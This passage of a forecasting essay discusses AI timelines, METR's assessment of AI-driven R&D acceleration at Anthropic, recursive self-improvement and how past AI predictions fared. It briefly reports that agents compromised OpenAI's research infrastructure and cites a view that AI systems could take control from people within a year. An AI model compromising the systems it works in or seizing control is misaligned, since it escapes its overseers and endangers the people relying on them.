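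METR had already conceded much of Naam's point about the gap. It had found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. It expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary over several orders of magnitude, and a 33-fold gap, about one and a half orders of magnitude, is within that range. But METR also found similar exponential trends outside software, at different levels, which supports the view that messy work lags behind by a fixed number of doublings. OpenAI's results fit that view at 50% success but fit Naam's better at 80%.

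The months Naam examined were also unusual. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down part of its training system, later restoring it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Those events could have slowed the agents or changed the work researchers gave them, so four months of data from one company can't establish a long-term growth rate.

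### Curves that level off

Some critics doubt that the charts show exponential growth. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger splained, examines four benchmarks that the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick had offered as evidence of it. All four have a maximum score of 100%. Mollick's curve for OpenAI's GDPval test had a doubling time of 237 days and would have passed 100% around 21 April 2026. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the exponential curve was already above the scores of the eight latest models, and an S-curve would fit better.

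splained is right that an exponential is the wrong curve for a percentage. But scores flatten near 100% even when a model's odds of success keep doubling, so the slowdown belongs to the test. Epoch AI's index exists partly to see past it by bringing in harder benchmarks as the old ones fill up.

METR's horizon has no such maximum, so splained offers a different objection. Once an AI is good enough to benefit from working longer on a problem, its horizon may grow simply because companies let it run longer. That worry is reasonable, but Redwood Research found fast growth in 2026 even among models that were cheap to run. METR also tested other curves in 2025 and found that an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a straight line. It has seen no sign of the slowdown that would justify an S-curve.

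### The horizon that strong AI needs

Forecasters would lack a target even if they could measure real work perfectly. METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate every job. The horizon is closer to what a newcomer could do in eight hours than to what an experienced employee could, the tasks it is based on are mainly software tasks, and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

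It is also unclear what a very long task would be. METR counts only work that nobody can easily split into independent parts, so solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is still a one-hour task. If managers can divide most jobs into pieces of a few days, a horizon of a week might be enough. But Dwarkesh Patel argues that employees are valuable because of what they learn over months, and if he is right, perhaps no finite horizon on self-contained problems would be enough.

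The table projects forward from October 2026 to show when agents would reach several possible targets at 80% success. The first column of dates starts from the nine hours the charts imply for OpenAI's agents, and the other two start from Naam's 16 minutes.

| Horizon needed | From 9 hours, doubling every 4 months | From 16 minutes, doubling every 4 months | From 16 minutes, doubling every 8 months |
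|---|---|---|---|
| A month of full-time work | Early 2028 | Late 2029 | End of 2032 |
| A year | Spring 2029 | Early 2031 | Spring 2035 |
| Ten years | Mid-2030 | Early 2032 | Mid-2037 |

A more distant target adds fairly little delay, as in Kokotajlo's calculation for coding uplift, but slowing the doubling time from four months to eight adds three to five and a half years. If the 19-month doubling time from the rough fit were right, agents would not reach a one-month horizon until about 2041 or a one-year horizon until about 2047.

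Another year of data from OpenAI would distinguish between these possibilities, if the company keeps its method the same. The 80% horizon would grow from 16 minutes to more than two hours by October 2027 if it doubled every four months, but only to about 25 minutes if it doubled every 19 months.

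## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

Forecasters who extend the trend in time horizons usually assume a steady doubling time. If AI systems now help build their successors, that doubling time should shrink, and strong AI could arrive well before those forecasters expect. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal records for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026.

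### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports that most of the METR staff on the project had come to believe that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Their estimate covers only "well-specified" tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that a program or a language model can mark.

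Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, the amount of code written and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the data covered three unreleased models that finished training between July and October.

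METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old rate, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up, but that none explains why it has lasted. The speed-up began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. METR still thinks that causes other than AI mattered a great deal in those first months.

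People still direct the research. Staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, and that it does not yet make major contributions alone. One researcher described finding promising directions "entirely because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude". METR also saw early signs of AI doing research independently in several parts of the training process. Rodriguez cites Anthropic's own figures, according to which the share of the company's research work that Claude did from start to finish, with people supervising, rose from almost none in early 2026 to about a quarter by August.

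METR looked for anything that might halt progress in the next 12 months, including shortages of training data, compute for training or experiments, and new ideas for algorithms. It found no strong bottleneck, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of several possible bottlenecks changed more than once as Anthropic supplied more detail.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the cuts by saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. It reached its own conclusions,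 but two Anthropic employees collected data and did analysis for the project.

Anthropic's public risk report in August had put the speed-up lower, at "less than a factor of 2", and METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers, according to Rodriguez. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI making two years of progress happen in one. In a later filing for its stock-market listing, the company wrote that it had crossed that threshold, basing this partly on what it expects from its next models.

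### What the benchmark scores support

The main public evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development is the faster rise in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index since October 2025. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the old rate was about 16 points a year, the new one is about 30. That is less than half the 67 points a year that Anthropic calculated when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, so that pace did not last, but progress remained faster than before October 2025.

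Anthropic's estimate, in its documentation for the Claude Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the scores of these unreleased models rule out the sceptical view that Mythos Preview was a single jump, with the same pace before and after it. He points out that a sceptic could still hold that view if only the public models were counted.

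Toby Ord accepts that progress has sped up, but by less. He argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time gain, and that without this gain progress has been only about 1.4 times as fast. On the rates above, that treats about eight points of the year's progress as a one-time jump, roughly Mythos Preview's lead over the previous model. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that the test scores are not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left in. METR did report that the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. The choice between 1.4 and 1.9 therefore depends partly on how much one trusts METR's reading of documents that other outsiders cannot see.

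The acceleration also looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with those of other companies instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. Epoch AI's public index, which covers all the developers, was still rising by about 15 points a year in August, the same rate as before. But that index leaves out unreleased models, where much of Anthropic's gain appeared. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

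METR lists possible errors in both directions. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison, and messy work may not have sped up as much as work that is easy to grade. In the other direction, the index has sometimes risen less than real-world impact. For example, scores on mathematics tests have hardly accelerated, although AI solved famous open problems during the same months.

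### Labour uplift and overall speed

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

A labour uplift of 12 doesn't make the whole field move 12 times as fast. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and an experiment that takes a week still takes a week when its designer works faster. Each extra idea also tends to be less valuable than the last. Economists often represent such diminishing returns with an exponent below 1:

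speed of progress = (labour uplift)^0.25

With an illustrative exponent of 0.25, a twelvefold uplift would multiply a company's speed by about 1.9 (12 to the power of 0.25), so it could be consistent with METR's estimate. At the same exponent, a company would need a 16-fold uplift to double its speed through labour alone.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a higher exponent, 0.55, but applies it only to software progress (better algorithms and training methods). Growth in training compute contributes perhaps half of overall progress and doesn't speed up when researchers do. The table compares the two approaches, and its last column assumes that software accounts for half of overall progress.

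| Labour uplift | Overall speed, exponent 0.25 | Software speed, exponent 0.55 | Overall speed, if software is half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

An overall speed-up of 1.7 from AI therefore implies a labour uplift of about 5 on Greenblatt's exponent and about 8 on the lower one. This is why Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up all progress by 1.7 is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. It is also why Greenblatt, after Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain, wrote that he "would radically shorten" his timelines if the gain were real, in the title of his Redwood Research essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He took a true fourfold gain to mean that AI was worth as much as having every technical employee do everything four times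 as fast, including thinking and meetings, which he considered very unlikely.

METR gave the Slack polls very little weight because people answered them without much effort and one person's productivity is different from the company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar survey in a risk report, because few people took part, the questions were coarse and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

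METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. The trial randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to either allow or forbid AI tools. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

That trial no longer measures current AI, because its tools dated from early 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) includes data from a larger trial that METR ran later with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, though the uncertainty range included no gain. Many programmers also held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit. The 2025 trial still shows how far people can misjudge their own speed, but not how large the error is at Anthropic now.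 Even if the staff there overstate their gain by a factor of two, the true uplift would be 6.

Counting code has the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

### Whether more spending explains the gain

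METR excluded faster growth in training compute as the cause, but companies also use compute for experiments. In the view of Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, this could account for much of what METR credits to AI. If AI makes researchers several times as productive, they generate more ideas than the company has chips to test, so it has a strong incentive to buy more chips. He uses Greenblatt's model:

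software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Once he allows for extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. He adds that the result doesn't depend on this particular equation.

As a simplified example, suppose AI doubles research labour and the company doubles its research compute to match, so that progress runs twice as fast. Doubling labour alone would make progress 1.46 times as fast, so AI accounts for 46% of the gain if its contribution is counted first. If the extra compute is counted first, it raises the speed to 1.37 times the original, and AI accounts for the remaining 63%. Both answers are valid because each input makes the other more useful, so there is no single correct percentage for AI's share of the gain.

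The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also attribute much of the gain to higher spending and other inputs. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by Dean Ball of OpenAI, mentions similar doubts from David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both giving personal opinions. Between them, the sceptics objected that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing faster than its models' abilities, and that the redactions leave the study without enough hard evidence.

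For predicting when strong AI will arrive, how much of the current acceleration is due to AI matters less than whether the acceleration can continue. It can continue for as long as the models improve if AI alone drives it, but if it also needs ever more compute, it will weaken when money, chips or electricity run short. Most of the evidence on those inputs suggests this will happen between about 2028 and the early 2030s. The objection that AI also needs more compute is therefore a stronger reason to doubt a runaway acceleration in the 2030s than to doubt fast progress in 2027.

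Companies could publish figures that would help settle the matter. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, including how researchers divide their time, how a company divides its compute, and what share of research spending goes to compute instead of people. It also recommends trials that compare people's work with AI's, since today's benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and seldom test whether a model can come up with research ideas or decide which to pursue.

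### Choosing which experiments to run

Anthropic's paper on AI building itself found that Claude still lagged behind people at choosing research goals. This is part of what researchers call "research taste", which ranges from picking a problem to guessing which experiment will be most informative. Weak taste limits how much automation can achieve, because a company with a fixed supply of chips gains little from many AI researchers that run poor experiments.

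AI may already be better at judging ideas than at setting goals. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts.

An AI that can pick the better of two ideas could save a company compute by discarding weak ideas before anyone tests them. But thinking of a good idea is harder, and the experiment doesn't show whether an AI would choose a problem worth solving.

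### How the AI Futures Project got to 2027

METR's report changed the AI Futures Project's forecast more than any other evidence. Before the report, Lifland's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was about 2030. Such a system could replace a company's human researchers. Five days after the report, he and his colleagues all expected one in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was about five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

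They used six methods.

| Method | How it works | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent rate of AI progress in a straight line, with no further speed-up from automation | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Extends staff's own reports of their productivity as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Extends Anthropic's figures for how much research AI does at each level of independence | Late 2027 |
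| Uplift per point | Extends the growing effect of each ECI point on the speed of software research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Assumes that software progress alone can feed on itself, which gives superintelligence in about a year | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The two dates for research taste depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its parameters. For uplift per point, the December date relies on staff's reports of their productivity being accurate, and the July date relies on AI having given no meaningful help a year ago, which would mean the whole speed-up has happened since.

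Five of the six methods point to 2027, but they are not fully independent. Most of them draw on Anthropic's data or METR's reading of it, so an error there would move several dates together. Davidson's model also relies on an assumption that Ege Erdil and others dispute. The method that relies most directly on staff's own reports gives the latest date, so overconfidence among employees doesn't explain the 2027 forecast. Lifland and colleagues think labour uplift may grow faster than exponentially.

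The earliest date comes from the group's own model, which simulates many futures under different assumptions. In August even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast in November. This was partly because Kokotajlo then thought AI doubled the productivity of software engineers. Even if it had doubled productivity in every other part of research too, overall progress would have been only about 1.2 times as fast, according to the table of labour uplifts. METR's staff had not expected much acceleration either, because research has diminishing returns and much of AI progress depends on compute.

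METR's estimate points to an outcome that the model had given a 4% chance. Something unlikely may have happened, the model may have been wrong, or METR's estimate may be too high. A 4% chance is odds of 1 to 24, so someone who trusted the model would need evidence 24 times as likely with such a speed-up as without it to consider the two equally probable. METR itself would not be surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3. Lifland and colleagues concluded that their model had been wrong. They considered changes to its parameters and structure but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

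They then used the same model for the filtered forecast, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. Those futures are very unlikely under the model, and in the typical one AI's research taste had already matched a median human researcher's by September. February 2027 is therefore the least trustworthy of the six dates. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later, because growth was slower in the futures that fit both figures.

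A projection from those two figures depends heavily on small differences in the data. Between May and November the extra speed from AI would have grown from 0.2 to 0.7, a factor of 3.5 in six months. If it grew by the same factor in each of the next two six-month periods, progress would reach almost 10 times the old speed by November 2027. If the speed-up in May had been 1.4 instead of 1.2, the same method would give about 3 times. METR's range for the present runs from 1.3 to 3, so nobody can confidently tell 1.2 from 1.4.

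### Who changed their minds

Several well-known forecasters changed their views in the same direction. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. He now says he was seriously wrong, and that the report substantially raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within one or two years. Shlegeris puts the chance that a company builds superintelligence within the next year at about one in three.

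Paul Christiano's change of view matters most for his older debate with Yudkowsky about whether AI progress will be sudden. After METR's report, he gave three days of talks and an interview to Dwarkesh Patel. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano now thinks that AI is on course for very rapid progress very soon, that AI systems could take control from people within six to twelve months, and that companies should pause until they are better at alignment and security. His original view that the feedback loop builds gradually could still be right about AI research. But a takeover that soon would leave almost no time for world output to double over four years first, as he once predicted.

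Mowshowitz worries that some people are overreacting. He considers superintelligence in 2027 a real possibility but does not expect it. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if no company were close to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028. He also asks why the report surprised anyone, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing the same acceleration for months. His question has some force, because independent confirmation should greatly change the views of forecasters who had discounted the companies' statements as advertising, but only slightly change the views of people who already believed them.

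### Whether the loop can keep itself going

A doubling of research speed doesn't prove that each improvement will bring the next one sooner, because AI assistants could double the pace once without raising it further. Ramez Naam, who also criticizes the capability charts, calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as current data suggest before it could sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress very fast compared with other technologies, and admits that forecasters have often underestimated it.

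The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much faster research goes when AI improves and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency doubles the research labour that AI supplies, and each new doubling requires 30% more research than the one before. If research speed scales with labour to the power of 0.25, research becomes 1.19 times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 9% longer and progress slows. If the exponent is 0.55, research becomes 1.46 times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 11% less time and progress keeps accelerating until compute or something else runs short.

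So two reasonable values of the exponent lead to opposite futures, and METR's estimate fits both. In July, METR (2026) described *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by two of its researchers and seven other economists that works through a series of simple models of this kind. Under these models, a speed-up that stayed near 2 through 2027 while AI did ever more of the research would support the lower exponent, whereas one that reached 4 without a matching rise in compute would be strong evidence for the higher one.

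Dean Ball thinks that talk of recursive self-improvement confuses two kinds of feedback. The first, which he calls "weak recursion", is when a technology is an important input into making more of the same technology, as iron tools help people make iron. This has long been normal in AI research, and he thinks it calls for no special alarm. The second, which he opposes, is letting AI control the development of its successors with little practical human oversight. METR's evidence suggests that Anthropic is still at the weak kind, since people choose the goals and supervise the work, though the share of research that Claude leads is growing quickly.

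### Whether skill at AI research carries over

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that having an excellent automated AI researcher would not quickly lead a company to an AI that can do everyone else's job. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

Reed argues that AI becomes good at what it can practise. Programming is unusual because the internet has enormous amounts of finished code, so a model can study the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training a model on these to teaching a chess program from match commentary without any games. No website records the steps people took to close an investment deal or negotiate with an armed group.

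He thinks automated researchers couldn't fill the gap by simulation, because they couldn't tell whether a simulated negotiation resembled a real one. They would raise scores on the tests they had, but the gains might not hold up outside the laboratory. In programming, for example, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known coding test. Some information, such as which of several products customers will prefer, doesn't exist until somebody offers the products for sale.

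The natural reply is that an automated researcher could invent a better way of learning, one that lets AI pick up each job from a little experience, as a new employee does. Reed answers that researchers need a wide range of real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one, and that an isolated data centre doesn't have them. This argument is weaker than his point about practice. AI companies already have customers who bring them problems from many kinds of work, and models improved rapidly in 2026 at games they had never seen. A method that worked well on thousands of unfamiliar puzzles and business tasks would probably help with others, even if nobody could test it on all of them.

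His argument is most persuasive for work in which results take months to appear or depend on how other people react, because a faster researcher can't shorten the wait for evidence. That wait would create a gap between a Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI, which could do all white-collar work. The AI Futures Project thinks TED-AI could well arrive before 2028, which requires the gap to last only months. If Reed is right, companies would first have to put their systems into thousands of workplaces and learn from the failures, so automated research in 2027 could come years before strong AI.

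## How past forecasts have turned out

People have been predicting strong AI since the 1950s, and every predicted date that has passed was too early. Forecasts made since 2024 about smaller steps have mostly put those steps too late. Sceptics tend to cite the older record, and people who expect strong AI soon tend to cite the newer one, but neither is as clear a guide to when strong AI will arrive as it first appears.

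### Early predictions of strong AI

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made the best-known early prediction. In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed AI predictions, lists the deadline as 1985. In 1957, Simon had told an audience that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon's date.

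Simon's sentence is somewhat less bold in context. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, dates it to 1960 and points out that Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But he expected this for economic reasons. He still thought machines would be technically able to do those jobs, and in 1985 they weren't.

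The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that by 1978 a machine would be designing better machines and taking over science. By 1970 he had postponed the date by sixteen years, to about 1994, give or take ten years. In 1970 *Life* magazine famously quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, but the quotation may be false. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

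Most researchers were more cautious than the pioneers. The British AI researcher Donald Michie published a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, of whom 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The forecasts of 50 years or less were wrong, but the longer ones may still be right. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* concludes that researchers have not been answering "twenty years" every year since the field began.

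Individual forecasters also kept predicting dates that turned out to be too early. "Boys Who Cried AI" lists Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2001 guess that a self-improving AI would take off around 2008 or 2010. In 2005 Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, said he would be surprised if genuinely intelligent machines took more than fifteen years.

### Whether strong AI is always twenty years away

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 dated predictions made since 1950, reducing each to a single year. About a third predicted strong AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. Fifteen of the predicted dates had already passed. Those failed forecasts were similar to the rest, which suggested that newer forecasts shared the same errors.

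Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' forecasts were no different from other people's rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they misread a column in their spreadsheet, which recorded how each person had reached a prediction, as showing whether the person was an expert. Both accepted the correction. When Armstrong redid the analysis, 36% of the predictions still put strong AI 10 to 25 years ahead. Among people working specifically on general AI, 54% did.

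One cynical explanation for this clustering is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work seem relevant without risking an embarrassing failure during their career. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, suggests more kindly that when nobody can see a clear path to a technology, ten years feels like the soonest reasonable answer and more than fifty feels overconfident. He judged from a chart of forecasts that the median had moved back about one year for every year that passed. He also found that about 70% of the individual forecasts came from three small groups, so the forecasts are weak evidence about AI researchers in general.

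Surveys since 2016 have broken that pattern. AI Impacts asks researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the years by which they gave this a 50% chance, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio lists them in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Year of survey | Even odds by | Years away |
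|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

If the date had kept receding by a year each year, the 2024 answer would have been 2069. Still, 18 years is close to the wait that forecasters have always predicted. The answer also depends heavily on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could automate every occupation, the date was 2098, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. The latest round, reported in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, had a 10% response rate and probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at those conferences.

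The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a review written after ChatGPT's release, judged the researchers' forecasts "just right" overall, although AI had not yet mastered folding laundry or playing Angry Birds.

### Company leaders' dates

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), from the anonymous website Intelligibberish, gave him four out of ten, because some companies used agents in 2025 but most struggled to expand AI beyond trials. According to the same site's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), Elon Musk has predicted AGI "within the next year" for several years running. Dario Amodei had forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code, but when the date came he claimed this only for Anthropic's own code.

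Other leaders have kept their dates for strong AI fairly steady. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, recalls that in January 2025 Demis Hassabis put AGI three to five years away (2028 to 2030), and Amodei thought powerful AI quite likely within two to three years (2027 to 2028). Both gave similar dates in 2026, although Amodei added that it could take considerably longer. If they had been predicting strong AI a fixed number of years ahead, their dates would have moved later.

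### Forecasts that progress overtook

In an October 2026 review, Benjamin Todd argues that forecasters have been too cautious. He compared the previous 18 months of progress with forecasts by experts, superforecasters, the public and himself. Many of the forecasts came from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025. In the table, annualised revenue means a year's revenue at the current rate.

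| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
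| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment (most forecasters) | None by now | None |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. Experts underestimated it less. Todd thinks company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Assuming that what they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have given good forecasts. Todd's own forecasts were more accurate for time horizons than for benchmark scores. He forecast a time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, which seemed on track in October. He may have been too optimistic about revenue, since he expected the leading companies to reach $225 billion by the end of the year.

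Forecasters made their largest errors on mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the researchers' median date for AI solving an open problem such as a Millennium problem was about 2054. The Millennium problems are seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. OpenAI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or give substantial help in doing so, by 2040. Todd had put the chance by December 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who expected it. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

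The 2054 date is also odd given the same survey's 2042 date for machines that outperform people at every task. The two dates don't strictly conflict, because people hadn't solved these problems either, but few respondents seem to have thought about how the milestones relate.

Armstrong and Sotala had already explained in 2012 why such dates go wrong. They distinguished "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, from "insight", progress that needs a new idea. Forecasters are fairly good at predicting grind, such as the steady improvement of computer chips over decades. Insight is much harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for so long that a proof seemed unlikely soon. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with Claude. If strong AI needs an insight too, it could come much earlier or much later than people expect.

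### A second scorecard

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and graded his own forecasts, so a separate tally is useful. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the best benchmark scores by the end of the year. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
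| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 41% |

These forecasters did much better than Todd's. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better than people by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was higher than the figure Todd later gave for the end of 2026.

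The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was good in large part because some people answered the survey after OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% on the benchmark, a jump that few had predicted. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that score was already above the median forecast of people who answered before it, and people who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts.

Even this group badly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure, as the bolder forecasters would have done, gives only $19 billion.

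People who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast benchmark results slightly more accurately than people who expected it by 2030. This weakens the argument that a forecaster's good record on benchmarks is evidence for a short timeline.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project made dozens of specific predictions in *AI 2027*, so people can check it more closely than most scenarios. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that real events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall.

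The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Time horizons were on schedule compared with a typical run of the group's original model at the scenario's pace, but grew only 66% as fast as a line in its published chart, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories before averaging. Averaging them individually would have given 75%, which they considered less reliable.

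In the scenario, published in April 2025, the intelligence explosion (the rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence) starts about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. At 65% of that pace, it would start after 32 months and end after 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo got the same range, then moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in compute and staff to slow.

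In July the group raised its estimate of the pace to about 75%, and in August to between 70% and 90%. By the same arithmetic, a pace of 90% would put the start of the explosion in March 2027 and its end in the spring of 2028. On some measures, events moved faster than the story predicted. It put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts he examined, although its pace figures come from the people who wrote it.

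### How the authors' dates moved

Lifland told the podcaster Daniel Filan, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the group began writing in early 2024. By the time the scenario came out, it had moved to 2028. The next table tracks the group's dates for an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | What changed |
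|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model allowed for research getting harder |
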